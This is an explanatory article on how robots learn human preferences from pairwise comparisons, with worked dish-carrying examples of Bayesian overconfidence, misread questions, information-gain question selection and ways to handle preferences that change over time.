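# Overconfidence in robots' models of human preferences

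## How a robot learns preferences by asking

In preference learning, a robot infers how a person wants a task done from what that person does or says. Most household tasks have no single right execution. People differ over how fast an arm should move near them and how much room it should leave around a glass, so a manufacturer cannot set these preferences in the factory. The robot therefore gathers evidence from its user and builds a statistical model of what the user wants, using fairly simple arithmetic to calculate how probable its conclusions are. The robot is overconfident when it gives a conclusion about the person more probability than the evidence warrants. It may then stop asking too early and keep doing the wrong thing, even as it calculates a near-zero chance of error.

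Habibian, Jonnavittula and Losey (2021), in *Here's What I've Learned*, describe a robot arm that puts away dishes. Its user wants the arm to carry each dish close to the table, so that a dropped plate does not break, and to stack the dishes at the end. If the arm has already learned that the user wants the dishes stacked, but not how high to carry them, it performs two motions, one low over the table and one high, and the user picks the one they like better. The robot then adjusts its estimate of the user's preferences and asks again if it needs to.

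Comparisons are one of several ways to teach a robot, and they take little effort to answer. Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues (2017), in *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, point out that people struggle to steer a many-jointed arm through a good demonstration or to put a number on how good a motion was. Demonstrations can also mislead. Bıyık, Losey and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback*, cite research suggesting that people want an autonomous car to drive more timidly than they do. But a comparison carries at most one bit of information, the equivalent of a single yes or no. A robot that learns this way has to draw strong conclusions from few answers, so what it learns depends heavily on how much weight it gives each one.

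### Scoring a motion

The robot needs a way to turn "what the user wants" into something it can compute. It starts from features, which are measurable aspects of behaviour. In the dish example Habibian and colleagues use two: the height at which the arm carries the dish, and the distance between the dish and the stack when the arm puts it down. A reward function then scores each possible motion by how well it fits what the person wants. The usual form is a weighted sum:

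R(ξ) = θ · f(ξ) = θ_height × height + θ_stack × stacking distance

Here ξ (the Greek letter xi) stands for a motion, f(ξ) for its measured features and θ (theta) for the weights. A negative θ_height means higher motions score worse, so this user wants the dishes kept low. The designers fix the features in advance, and the robot learns only the weights. *APReL* (Bıyık, Talati and Sadigh, 2021), which presents a software library for this kind of learning, describes the linear form as a common assumption that keeps the calculations tractable.

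Doubling every weight doubles every score but doesn't change the ranking of motions. Bıyık and Sadigh (2018), in *Batch Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, therefore cap the length of the weight vector at 1, and Habibian and colleagues fix it at exactly 1. The robot has to learn the vector's direction, meaning which features matter, in what proportion, and with what sign.

At any moment, the robot's belief is a probability distribution over the reward functions the person might have. In working systems, the weight vector θ can take any value in a continuous range, and the software approximates the belief with a sample of candidate vectors (Bıyık and Sadigh draw 1,000). Two candidates, "carry low" and "carry high", are enough to show the method.

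### How likely each answer is

People do not always pick the motion that suits them best. They look away, or press the wrong button, or cannot see much difference. The robot allows for this with an answer model, an assumption about how likely a person with given preferences is to give each answer. Nearly all the work in this field uses the softmax model, which in the two-option case also goes by the name Bradley–Terry, after the statisticians who published it in 1952. For motions A and B:

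P(person picks A) = exp(β R(A)) / [exp(β R(A)) + exp(β R(B))] = 1 / (1 + exp(−β [R(A) − R(B)]))

The coefficient β (beta) is the assumed reliability of the person's answers. At β = 0, the model treats every answer as a coin toss. As β grows, the predicted probability that the person picks the higher-scoring motion approaches 1. The formula uses only the product of β and the reward difference, so raising β has the same effect on the predicted answer as widening the reward difference.

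Suppose the designers assume that 90% of the time, a user picks the motion that suits them better. Setting the formula equal to 0.9 gives exp(−β × difference) = 1/9, so β times the reward difference must be ln 9, or about 2.2. If the two motions differ by one unit of reward, β is about 2.2. Halving the reward difference while keeping β the same lowers the product to 1.1 and the predicted reliability to 75%. This is sensible because people do find it harder to tell similar motions apart.

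Many systems add a third answer for when the two options seem about equal. In *Asking Easy Questions*, Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019) let users reply "About Equal" and give the model a threshold below which a person notices no difference. When the threshold is zero, the model reduces to the softmax formula.

### Three answers

Bayes' rule tells the robot how to combine an answer with what it believed before. In odds form it is one multiplication:

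new odds = old odds × (probability of this answer if "low" is true ÷ probability of this answer if "high" is true)

The robot starts by treating "low" and "high" as equally likely preferences, so the odds are 1 to 1. The user then picks the low motion. The answer model gives that pick a probability of 0.9 if the user prefers low and 0.1 if the user prefers high, in which case the pick was a slip. Multiplying the starting odds by the ratio of these probabilities gives odds of 9 to 1, or a 90% probability that the user prefers low.

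The robot shows another pair of motions with the same height gap, and the user again picks the low one. The robot's odds for "carry low" rise to 81 to 1, a probability of 98.78%. After a third low pick, the odds are 729 to 1, or 99.86%. Picking the high motion at any point would have divided the odds by 9 instead of multiplying them by 9.

The repeated multiplication assumes, as Bıyık, Losey and colleagues state, that each answer is independent of the others given the person's preferences. A second low pick therefore counts for as much as the first. If whatever led the user to a wrong pick the first time also affects the second pick, the second pick should count for less.

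### Choosing what to ask

Each answer gives the robot at most one bit of information, so researchers have put much of their effort into choosing good questions, which they call active learning. Sadigh and colleagues treated the robot's belief about the person's preferences as a volume and had the robot choose the question whose answer was expected to remove the most of it. They bounded the number of questions needed to converge, and in a simulated driving task their method reached the desired reward function faster than methods that did not choose questions actively.

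Bıyık, Palan and colleagues then found that the question that scores best under this rule shows the person the same motion twice. Under every hypothesis, each answer to such a question has a probability of one half, so either answer halves the weight of every hypothesis. That is as much volume as a two-option question can remove on average, but once the robot rescales its probabilities to add up to 1, its belief is unchanged. They argue that the rule had worked in practice because the optimisation software tends to settle on some other, locally good question before it finds this useless one. Even then, the questions could be very hard to answer. In their example, a robot that is unsure how fast to reach for a plate offers a choice between 4.9 and 5.1 metres per second.

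Their replacement was information gain, the amount by which the robot expects an answer to reduce its uncertainty. Uncertainty here means Shannon entropy, written H and measured in bits: 1 bit for an even choice between two possibilities, 0 for certainty. There are two equivalent ways to write the gain:

information gain = H(θ) − expected H(θ after the answer) = H(answer) − expected H(answer, given θ)

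The left-hand version is the definition. The right-hand one is easier to use, and it explains why the questions get easier. It takes the robot's uncertainty about what the person will answer and subtracts the uncertainty that would remain if the robot knew the person's preferences. A good question is one whose answer the robot cannot predict but the person can give without hesitation. For two identical motions both terms are 1 bit and the gain is zero. For the opening question about the dishes the terms are 1 and 0.47, so the gain is 0.53 bits. The same formula gives the value of each further question as the low picks come in:

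| Low picks so far | Odds, low to high | Probability of "carry low" | Expected gain from the next question |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 1 | 50% | 0.53 bits |
| 1 | 9 to 1 | 90% | 0.21 bits |
| 2 | 81 to 1 | 98.78% | 0.030 bits |
| 3 | 729 to 1 | 99.86% | 0.0035 bits |

Bıyık, Palan and colleagues compared the two rules in three settings. Fifteen people tried two simulated tasks, driving and tossing an object into baskets, and 12 people worked with a Fetch robot, which has one arm on a wheeled base. Each person answered 15 questions from each rule, in random order and without knowing which rule was which. Participants found the information-gain questions easier in all three settings, and in the two simulated tasks they also preferred the behaviour the robot learned from those questions. The groups were small, but the results agree with the simulations in the same paper.

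The 2019 paper included a proof that choosing the best single question each time comes close to the best possible sequence. But in their later journal article, Bıyık and colleagues write that information gain has no such guarantee, because a question's expected value can rise after certain answers. In the dish example, if the user picks low and then high, the odds return to even, and the value of the next question rises from 0.21 back to 0.53 bits.

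The APReL library includes other selection rules that look for the best behaviour directly, without trying to learn the whole reward function. Still, Zhou and Biyik (2026), in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, call information gain the state of the art for reward functions with few parameters. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) also uses information gain but changes the model of how people answer. The standard model does not account for what people attend to, so the paper gives each feature its own β in each question.

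Every quantity in the table comes from the robot's belief and its answer model. The person's only input is the three picks, so the last column would be the same if all three had been mistakes. Habibian and colleagues prove that information gain shrinks to zero as the robot asks more questions, if the user's preferences stay fixed and every answer agrees with them. But the gain can also be near zero when neither condition holds, so the robot cannot tell from the gain alone whether they do.

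### What 99.86% means

If 1,000 users want the dishes low and 1,000 want them high, and each picks the motion they prefer 90% of the time, independently on each question, then about 729 of those who want low will pick low three times in a row, as will about one of those who want high. The robot's odds of 729 to 1 are the ratio of these two groups. The remaining 0.14% covers only the possibility that the user wants high and picked low by mistake all three times.

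The figure is a probability that holds only if the answer model is accurate, the person's preferences stay fixed, and the listed features cover what the person cares about. A real user may answer wrongly more often than one time in ten. They may have bought unbreakable plates since the last question, or picked the low motion because it was also slower, when speed is not a listed feature. More answers of the same kind do not help, because the robot interprets them all under the same assumptions. Bıyık, Palan and colleagues acknowledge that their method is limited by the accuracy of the answer model.

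Suppose that after the three answers an engineer still sees a 5% chance that one of the assumptions is wrong, and that if so, the answers give no information about height. The probability of "carry low" is then 0.95 × 99.86% + 0.05 × 50%, or about 97.4%, and the odds fall from 729:1 to about 37:1. The 5% is invented, but even a modest doubt about the model outweighs the 0.14% uncertainty calculated from the model.

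Convergence means that further answers hardly change the robot's belief. The robot can check this by itself, and by the last row of the table its belief has more or less converged. Correctness means that what the robot learned matches what the person wants. Researchers often measure it with the cosine of the angle between the learned and true weight vectors, which is 1 when the two point the same way. Bıyık and Sadigh present this measure as a test of convergence, by which they mean convergence to the truth. Computing it requires the true weights, which they know only because they created the simulated users.

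A robot is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right, so that when it reports 99.86%, it is right 99.86% of the time. A calibrated robot will therefore still be wrong in about one in 730 such kitchens, and a robot that is right about one user may still be badly overconfident across all of them. Zhou and Biyik measure calibration in two ways. Expected calibration error groups predictions by their stated confidence and compares each group's confidence with how often its predictions came true. The Brier score averages the squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome. They ran this test on one simulated walking task, and in their main experiments the "answers" are draws from the softmax model itself. A good score under those conditions is evidence that the inference method works, but not that real people answer as the model expects. When Zhou and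 Biyik used answers from crowd-sourced human annotators, none of the methods they compared predicted those answers well, which they attributed to the annotators wanting different things.

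## Allowing for mistaken answers

The dish-carrying robot assumes that each pick has a 90% chance of being right. It uses that one figure for every reason a person might pick the wrong motion, although some reasons do much more damage than others. Some mistakes only make the robot too sure of a correct conclusion, while others lead it to a wrong conclusion that it becomes surer of as it asks more questions of the same kind.

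### Slips, close calls and misreadings

A slip is a mistake unrelated to the question, such as pressing the wrong button when the user meant to pick the low motion. *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (2026) simulates slips by flipping each answer with a fixed probability, adapting a method from an earlier set of simulated teachers called B-Pref. The softmax model handles slips poorly because its predicted error rate shrinks towards zero as the difference in reward between the options grows. If two motions differ by three units of reward instead of one, the model predicts a wrong pick once in 730 answers and treats a single answer as 729-to-1 evidence. If the user also presses the wrong button 5% of the time, that answer is really only about 18.5-to-1 evidence.

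The softmax model fits close calls well, meaning mistakes between options that are nearly as good as each other. *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation* (Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues, 2024) describes a study in which people chose which of two patients should receive a kidney and saw some of the pairs again in later sessions. On certain pairs, participants departed from their usual choice 10–18% of the time, and they seemed to vary more on pairs they found difficult. However, these figures measure inconsistency, so they don't include mistakes that a person makes consistently.

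A user may misunderstand what the robot's question varies. Suppose the robot's high motion also happens to be faster. A user who thinks the robot is asking about speed may pick it, even though they want the dishes kept low. *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Kethireddy and Das, 2026) gives other examples of errors tied to what the options look like. A viewer may miss a small object that matters, or misjudge a motion because large changes in joint torque make it look unstable. Such errors recur whenever the robot asks the same kind of question, which violates the independence assumption used with Bayes' rule in the dish example.

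### When the robot trusts the user too much

Suppose the user slips 30% of the time while the robot still assumes 10%. Each low pick should then multiply the odds that the user wants the dishes low by 0.7 ÷ 0.3, or 2.33, but the robot multiplies them by 9. Three low picks in a row justify odds of 12.7 to 1, or a probability of 92.7%, while the robot calculates 99.86%.

Among 1,000 users who want low and 1,000 who want high, 343 of the first group and 27 of the second will now pick low three times. The robot reaches the same near-certainty that each of these 370 users wants low, but it is wrong about 27 of them, or one in 14, rather than the one in 730 its model predicts.

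Still, right picks outnumber wrong ones by 7 to 3, so the robot's belief tends towards the truth as answers accumulate. The majority of answers is wrong for 21.6% of users after three answers, and for 2.6% after 21. The robot's odds are too extreme throughout (they equal the correct odds raised to the power 2.6), but they usually end up supporting the true preference. The harm comes when the robot acts on these odds or stops asking questions after only a few answers.

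### When most answers are wrong

Suppose the user wants the dishes low but misreads the height questions, and picks the high motion 60% of the time. Out of 20 answers, about 12 will be for high and eight for low. The robot multiplies its odds by 9 for each of the four net picks for high, reaching 9⁴, or 6,561 to 1, in favour of the false hypothesis. After 40 answers, there will typically be eight net wrong picks, and the odds will be about 43 million to 1.

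A robot that knew about the 60% error rate would draw the opposite conclusion from the same 20 answers. Each high pick would favour "low" by 0.6 ÷ 0.4, or 1.5 to 1, so the surplus of four high picks would give odds of about 5 to 1 that the user wants the dishes low. A robot that merely trusted the user less, assuming a 30% error rate, would still favour "high" by about 30 to 1.

Error rates above one half occur in real data. In *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026), human comparisons of a simulated robot hand manipulating a pen contradicted the task's built-in reward function 60% of the time in one dataset and 55% in the other. Some of these people may have been judging the motions by standards the built-in reward leaves out, so the figures do not show that the answers were mistaken. But the answers affect a robot that treats them as evidence about that reward function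 in the same way mistakes would. When the researchers added artificial errors to a four-legged walking task, every preference-based method they tested got worse as the error rate approached 50%.

### Where a mistaken belief settles

In *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, Berk (1966) showed that, under certain conditions, a Bayesian belief ends up confined to a particular set of hypotheses as data accumulate, even if the assumed model is wrong. The set contains only the truth when the model is correct, but it may contain several hypotheses when the model is wrong, and the belief need not settle on one of them.

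The hypotheses in the set are the ones that best predict the data. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics*, prove a version of this result for very general models: belief concentrates near the hypotheses with the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence from the actual distribution of the data. For a question with a few possible answers, *Singular Equilibrium and Selection of Narratives* (2026) gives the divergence as

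D(P‖Q) = Σ P(y) log [P(y) / Q(y)]

Here P(y) is how often the person gives answer y, and Q(y) is how often the hypothesis predicts it. With logarithms to base 2, the result is in bits per answer. It is zero when the predictions match the person's answer frequencies exactly. A model is correctly specified if at least one of its hypotheses matches them exactly for every question the robot can ask, and misspecified otherwise.

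The table applies the formula to a user who wants the dishes low, while the robot assumes a 10% error rate throughout.

| Actual share of wrong answers | Divergence of "wants low" | Divergence of "wants high" | Belief moves towards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0 bits | 2.54 bits | low |
| 30% | 0.22 bits | 1.49 bits | low |
| 50% | 0.74 bits | 0.74 bits | neither |
| 60% | 1.08 bits | 0.45 bits | high |

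At 60%, both hypotheses predict the answers badly, but "wants high" does better by 0.63 bits per answer. Over 20 answers that adds up to 12.7 bits, the same 6,561 to 1 ratio as before. Bayes' rule only compares the hypotheses with each other, so the robot's confidence grows even though neither fits the answers well.

The 50% row describes a user who answers at random. The two hypotheses tie, and the robot's odds wander without settling, often far from even. After 20 random answers, there is about a 50% chance that the robot's odds favor one of the hypotheses by at least 6,561 to 1.

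So far, the share of misread questions has been fixed, but a robot that chooses its own questions can change that share as its belief changes. Suppose the user errs 10% of the time on plain height questions and 60% of the time on confusing ones, where the high motion is also faster. If the robot asks a fixed mixture of the two, its belief still tends towards the truth unless more than four-fifths of the questions are confusing. But a robot that already leans towards "high" might build its questions around fast, high motions. It would then ask mostly confusing questions, and the answers would strengthen its mistaken belief.

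Recent work analyses such loops in general terms. *Epistemic Traps* (Xu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) shows that when a learner's actions determine what data it sees, a false belief can persist because the actions it leads to produce data that support it. The experiments use language models from six families, and one example is a model that cannot tell a user's approval from accuracy. *Dynamic Decision-Making under Model Misspecification* (2026) predicts a belief's long-run behaviour from the direction in which each action's evidence shifts it on average. Depending on these directions, the belief converges or cycles. The dish robot would cycle between two beliefs only if each led it to ask questions whose answers favoured the other.

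### Why the next question does not expose the error

Suppose the user wants the dishes low but answers the first three questions incorrectly, leaving the robot with odds of 729 to 1 for "high". If the user then answers correctly 90% of the time, it will take, on average, fewer than four more height questions to return the odds to even.

A robot that chooses questions by information gain is unlikely to ask more about height once it is confident of the user's preference. At 99.86% confidence, it expects another height question to yield about 0.0035 bits, compared with 0.53 bits for a question on which its odds are even. If it has yet to learn how the user wants the dishes stacked, it expects about 150 times more information from a stacking question and asks that instead. When both motions in the stacking question have the same height, the height terms cancel out of the reward difference, so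 the answer gives no information about height. The expected gain from a height question keeps falling as the robot grows more confident, even if it is mistaken, and is only 0.0004 bits at odds of 6,561 to 1.

One partial remedy is to ask some questions on a fixed schedule. In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026), a learner requests demonstrations under different physical conditions, such as changes in an object's mass or friction. It first goes through all the conditions in turn, without using its own estimate of the reward function, and chooses conditions by information gain only once that estimate is reliable. In the paper's experiments, this method needed up to five times fewer demonstrations than the alternatives. A dish robot could similarly begin with a set number of height and stacking questions, though some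 would be about things it already has right. But the paper's main analysis assumes that the robot knows how reliable the expert is. When that assumption is wrong, the guarantees include an extra error proportional to how far the expert falls short of optimal behaviour.

### Noisy answers and noisy preferences

Keswani and colleagues tested how well active learning works under two kinds of noise. They simulated people who score each option with a weighted sum of 3 to 15 features, and gave each one 5 to 50 comparisons. One learner chose the comparisons at random. A Bayesian learner chose them by information gain, and another active learner chose pairs close to the boundary between its own predicted answers. The researchers measured how often the learned weights matched the simulated person's answers on 1,000 new comparisons, and averaged the results over 50 simulated people.

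In the response-noise simulation, the person correctly calculates the difference in score between the two options, but a random error then shifts it. The person therefore often chooses wrongly when the scores are close, but rarely when they are far apart. The Bayesian learner remained more accurate than random questioning even at high noise levels. At a noise level of 2 (the standard deviation of the error), it became more accurate after as few as 20 comparisons. The boundary-based learner beat random questioning only when the noise was low.

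In the preference-noise simulation, the simulated person draws new weights around a fixed average before each comparison, so they might care about height slightly more on one question than on the next. Neither active learner did better than random questioning at almost any noise level above zero, probably because moving the options further apart no longer makes the choice more reliable. Doubling every feature difference doubles the average difference in score, but it also doubles the effect of the varying weights, so the error rate stays the same.

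Choosing questions carefully therefore helps most when people make mistakes in the way the softmax model expects. Keswani and colleagues found a similar pattern when simulated people chose by if-then rules but the learners assumed they used a weighted sum of features. When there were few features, learners that selected their questions were no more accurate than those that asked random ones, and sometimes less accurate. All these results measure how accurately the learners predicted answers, not how confident they were.

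### Changing the assumed reliability

The simplest protection against mistaken answers is for the robot to assume a higher error rate. If it assumes 30%, three agreeing answers give it 92.7% confidence, which is correct for a user who errs that often. However, the robot then has to ask more questions. To reach odds of 729 to 1, it needs eight net agreeing answers instead of three. For a user who errs only 10% of the time, that takes ten questions on average instead of about four. The expected information gain from the first question also falls from 0.53 to 0.12 bits.

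A robot that trusts its teacher too little can also cause the teacher to make more mistakes. In *Interactive Robot Education*, Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag simulated a fallible expert teaching a robot to reach a target square on a grid. The same expert made more mistakes when the robot underestimated the expert's competence than when it judged it correctly. The robot that underestimated the expert learned slowly, so it kept showing poor behaviours that were hard to tell apart.

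Akrour and colleagues treat the error level as unknown and let it differ from one answer to the next, because with a single fixed level one very large mistake could stop the robot from finding preferences that fit all the other answers. They tested this on a small wheeled robot that had to drive up to another robot. In one of the five runs, the expert made a mistake on the third answer, and the robot began to value having nothing in sight. It recovered one answer later. This is encouraging, but the task was simple and the experts were the researchers themselves.

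The robot can also estimate reliability from the answers. Bıyık and colleagues show how to learn β together with the reward weights, though this takes much more computation unless the robot uses an approximation. Suppose the dish robot starts out thinking that a 10% and a 30% error rate are equally likely. Three low picks then give it odds of (0.9³ + 0.7³) ÷ (0.1³ + 0.3³), or about 38 to 1. Its confidence is therefore 97.5%, compared with 99.86% if it had assumed a 10% error rate.

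Learning a user's reliability works because unreliable people tend to contradict themselves. It fails when they are consistently wrong, since a user who misreads every height question in the same way looks highly reliable. Allowing for error rates above one half does not solve this. A user who wants a low height and errs 60% of the time looks the same as one who wants a high height and errs 40% of the time, because both answer "high" 60% of the time. The robot cannot distinguish these users from their height answers alone, however many it collects. It needs other information, such as which questions people tend to misread or how surprising the person's other inputs are.

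### "About Equal" and easier questions

The "About Equal" answer spares people from guessing when they cannot tell two motions apart. With δ as the threshold for noticing a difference, Bıyık and colleagues give the probability of a definite pick as:

P(picks A) = 1 / (1 + exp(δ − [R(A) − R(B)]))

Option B has the matching formula, and "About Equal" takes the remaining probability. The simulations set δ to 1. With that value, and with β times the reward difference still at 2.2, the dish user picks the right motion 77% of the time and the wrong one 4%, and answers "About Equal" 19% of the time. Wrong picks drop from 10% to 4%, but the user also chooses a motion less often.

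In simulations with 100 randomly chosen reward functions, adding the "About Equal" option consistently reduced the number of wrong answers. It also helped when the robot did not know the threshold and had to learn it. But the simulated users followed the same formula as the robot. A person who misreads the question does not feel unsure, so they have no reason to say "About Equal". The option can even make their mistakes more harmful, because the model now treats a definite pick as evidence of almost 20 to 1 instead of 9 to 1. Li and colleagues add that untrained people may not reliably notice when two motions are similar.

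The robot can also avoid close calls by asking easier questions, which information gain tends to favour. Participants in the user study by Bıyık and colleagues rated each question for ease on a seven-point scale, and questions chosen by information gain scored higher by margins that chance alone would produce less than once in 200. Participants also reported fewer pairs they could not tell apart, a difference that was statistically significant in the driving and tossing simulations but not on the real Fetch robot.

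Ease is only indirect evidence of accuracy, because nobody knows the participants' true preferences, so their mistakes can't be counted. In the simulations, where mistakes could be counted, information gain produced far fewer wrong answers than volume removal, especially early on, but only slightly fewer than random questions.

Easier questions can also backfire when the user misreads them. If the robot doubles the height difference to make the choice clearer, its answer model predicts a correct pick 98.8% of the time, and each pick multiplies the odds by 81. Two misread answers then bring the odds to 6,561 to 1.

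Bıyık and colleagues suggest making the questions clearer by adding a penalty that steers the robot towards pairs in which one feature differs much more than the others. This should prevent some misreadings, such as mistaking a question about height for one about speed, as long as speed is among the features the robot measures. But a question about one feature gives the robot little chance to notice a mistake about another.

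### Finding the bad answers

Other methods try to reduce the influence of wrong answers after the person has given them. Li and colleagues tested a leading one, RIME, which filters out answers that are probably wrong. Its designers built it for errors that are equally likely on every question. Li and colleagues corrupted 10% to 40% of the answers in simulated walking, running and manipulation tasks, and tied the errors to features of the motions. In most settings, methods with no filter did better than RIME. Such a filter has to find answers that do not fit the overall pattern, and errors that follow their own pattern are harder to find. There were exceptions, such as a walking task in which errors tied to joint torque were easier to detect than random ones.

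Even random mistakes in the answers can eliminate the advantage of a better method. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (2026) uses comparisons to learn which behaviours a robot should avoid, and measures how far the learned costs are from the true ones. In a navigation task with no wrong answers, its method had an error of 16.8, against 42.7 for the standard Bradley–Terry approach. With 30% wrong answers, the errors were 82.8 and 79.6. In a driving task, the two methods had similar errors at every rate of wrong answers.

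*Asking Smarter Questions* follows a line of work that treats human error as a failure to teach particular features well. The robot looks for features that the person's demonstrations left unclear and asks comparison questions about them. This approach offers less protection against demonstrations that are clear but misleading.

Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, bring in outside information about each answer. They work with language models, which companies commonly train on human comparisons of written responses. A second language model estimates the probability that a cognitive bias influenced the chosen response, and the system lowers β for that answer accordingly:

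β = 1 / (1 + exp(−k [t − D]))

D is the estimated probability of bias, t is the level of D at which the system starts to discount answers heavily, and k sets how sharply it does so. An answer that looks sound gets a β close to 1, while one that looks badly biased gets a β close to 0 and has almost no effect. Because the estimate depends on the chosen response as well as the question, the system can still learn from people who avoid a common mistake.

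Horter and colleagues trained models on data in which biased answers outnumbered correct ones by three to one, a worse ratio than the dish user's 60%. These models chose the unbiased response more often than models trained with a fixed β. The method needs a reasonably good detector, plus about 20 labelled examples of each type of bias to correct the detector where it tends to be wrong more often than right. The researchers created the biased answers artificially, from test questions that have a correct response.

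A robot has no answer key for whether a user prefers dishes carried low or high. A detector might flag a question about height that people often mistake for one about speed, and the robot could then give answers to that question less weight. But if the robot discounted a user's choice of high simply because most people prefer low, it would replace that user's preference with the majority's.

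## Allowing for preferences that change

An answer can be correct when the user gives it and out of date six months later. Suppose the user who wanted the dishes carried low buys unbreakable plates and now wants them carried high, clear of the glasses on the table. The old answers no longer describe what the user wants, but the standard calculation still gives them as much weight as when they were new.

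After ten low picks in a row, the odds for "carry low" are 9¹⁰, or about 3.5 billion to 1. Each high pick divides them by 9, so the user has to pick high ten times just to bring the odds back to even. After twenty low picks it would take twenty high ones, so a robot that has served someone well for longer is slower to detect that they want something else.

### Kinds of change

The new plates cause a sudden switch, in which one preference replaces another between two questions. Preferences can also drift, as when a user gets used to the arm and lets it pass a little closer each week. Some preferences only appear to change because they depend on context, such as whether guests have left glasses on the table. A user who has never owned a robot may still be finding out what they like. Sometimes the robot causes the change, for instance by carrying dishes high for so long that the user comes to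 expect it.

*HorizonBench* (Li, Paranjape and colleagues, 2026) reports how often preferences changed among 160 people followed for 13 weeks. Participants described a new experience they had planned for the next two weeks and rated six of their preferences that it might affect, on a seven-point scale. They rated the same six again at the next survey. After 17.5% of the 470 events with complete ratings (95% confidence interval 13.2% to 21.9%), between two and five of the six ratings had moved by at least three points. This count includes large changes whatever their cause, so some of them might have happened without the event.

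Preferences can also change without a life event. In the kidney study that Keswani and colleagues describe, participants answered 60 comparisons a day for ten days. For many of them, the weights that best explained their choices varied considerably from day to day.

### Building a switch into the model

The robot can allow for sudden changes by including them in its calculation. Suppose it assumes a 2% chance, before each question, that the user's preference has flipped since the last one. If p is its probability for "carry low" after the last answer, its probability just before the next answer is:

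p′ = 0.98p + 0.02(1 − p)

The robot then applies Bayes' rule to the answer as usual. Each low pick still multiplies the odds by 9, but the 2% allowance lowers them again before the next question. Repeated low picks therefore cannot raise the probability above about 99.7%, or odds of 392 to 1.

If the user now picks high, the robot's confidence in "low" falls to 83%. A second high pick lowers it to 33%, so its estimate now favors "high". Without the allowance for changing preferences, one high pick after ten low ones would have left the odds at 387 million to 1 in favor of "low".

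The drawback is that the robot cannot tell a change in preference from a slip. If a user who still wants the dishes carried low presses the wrong button once, the robot's confidence also falls to 83%, which is the model's estimate of the probability that a first high pick is a slip. The drop is usually brief, since the next low pick restores confidence to 97.5%. But a user who errs 10% of the time will slip on two successive questions about once in a hundred pairs, and the robot will then start carrying dishes high even though the user's preference hasn't changed.

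The assumed chance of a switch determines how the robot trades one error against the other:

| Assumed chance of a switch before each question | Highest confidence in "low" | After one high pick | After two | After three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 99.97% | 98% | 83% | 35% |
| 2% | 99.7% | 83% | 33% | 5% |
| 10% | 98.6% | 47% | 9% | 2% |

These rates are invented, and counting by questions is a simplification, because a user hardly has time to change if the robot asks three questions in a minute. A better model would tie the chance of a switch to elapsed time or to events. For example, a robot that learns its user has new plates could apply a single 15% chance of a switch, which would lower its confidence from 99.7% to 85%. One high pick would then lower it to 38%.

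Allowing for a switch also affects which questions the robot asks. In the model with fixed preferences, the expected information gain from another height question falls towards zero. With the 2% allowance, it never falls below about 0.054 bits, which is 15 times the gain in the fixed model after three low picks. If the robot asks its next 17 questions about stacking, its confidence about height decays to about 75% and the expected gain from a height question rises to 0.41 bits. The robot therefore returns to old topics without a fixed schedule.

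The allowance does not help when the preference depends on context. A user might want dishes low on weekdays and high at weekends, when there are guests. If the robot asks one height question a day, its confidence in "low" is back near 99.7% by Friday. Saturday's answer lowers it to 83% and Sunday's to 33%, so the robot begins Monday favouring "high", just as the user wants low again. The robot should not forget the weekday answers, because they are still good evidence about weekdays. It needs a feature for the presence of guests, or a separate belief for each situation, and it will need more answers to learn either.

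### Letting old answers fade

Other methods reduce the weight of old evidence instead of modeling the change itself. With discounting, the robot multiplies the logarithm of its odds by a fixed factor before adding each new answer. If the factor is 0.8, the last answer counts in full, the one before it counts as 0.8 of an answer, and the one before that as 0.64. The total can never exceed 1 ÷ (1 − 0.8), or five answers' worth. If each answer multiplies the odds by 9, they level off at 9⁵, or 59,049 to 1, and four contrary answers then take them past even.

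A sliding window keeps only the most recent answers. With a window of five, the odds also never exceed 59,049 to 1, and three high picks out of five give odds of 9 to 1 in favour of "high". Some systems instead restart when their predictions become poor.

These methods reduce the influence of old answers, but they do not necessarily make the robot's confidence correct. If there is a 2% chance that the user's preference has switched since the last answer, the robot should be at most 98% sure of it before asking again, which is odds of 49 to 1. A discounting robot that starts each question with odds of 59,049 to 1 is far too confident.

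For gradual drift, a common tool is the Kalman filter, which tracks a changing quantity through noisy measurements. Losey and O'Malley (2018), in *Including Uncertainty when Learning from Human Corrections*, apply it to a robot whose user adjusts its motion, for example by pushing the arm away from a laptop. Their model of the user's weights includes process noise, a random change from one correction to the next:

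θₜ = θₜ₋₁ + mₜ, where mₜ has mean zero and covariance M

Losey and O'Malley intend this equation to model people who unintentionally vary what they ask for, and describe the preferences as "noisily constant". But the small random changes accumulate, so it can also describe slow drift.

The simplest case has one weight that the robot measures directly, with measurement noise of variance N. If P is the robot's variance after the last correction, the next correction moves its estimate by a fraction K of the gap between what it expected and what it saw:

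K = (P + M) / (P + M + N), new P = (1 − K)(P + M)

If N = 1 and P starts at 1, then without process noise the first correction moves the estimate halfway to the value it indicates, and the hundredth moves it only 1% of the way. With M = 0.01, K levels off at about 9.5%. If the user's preference jumps to a new value after the hundredth correction, the robot covers half the distance in seven more corrections, compared with about a hundred without process noise.

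Losey and O'Malley point out that the filter lets the robot calculate its next uncertainty before it sees the correction, and they use this to choose informative situations in advance. But this property is a weakness when the robot is overconfident. A surprising correction moves the estimate further than an expected one would, yet leaves the robot with the same stated uncertainty.

### Forgetting where predictions fail

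The methods so far also forget everything at the same rate. A user with new plates has changed their mind about height, but probably not about stacking. Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy (2026), in *PEARL*, propose a learner that forgets only where its predictions have been poor. They developed it to choose between responses from language models, where the system shows a user one response and learns only the user's rating of that response.

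A small neural network predicts the rating. It represents each combination of user and response as a list of 128 numbers, g, and the system keeps a matrix A that accumulates the combinations it has seen. Its uncertainty about a response is:

σ = √(gᵀ A⁻¹ g)

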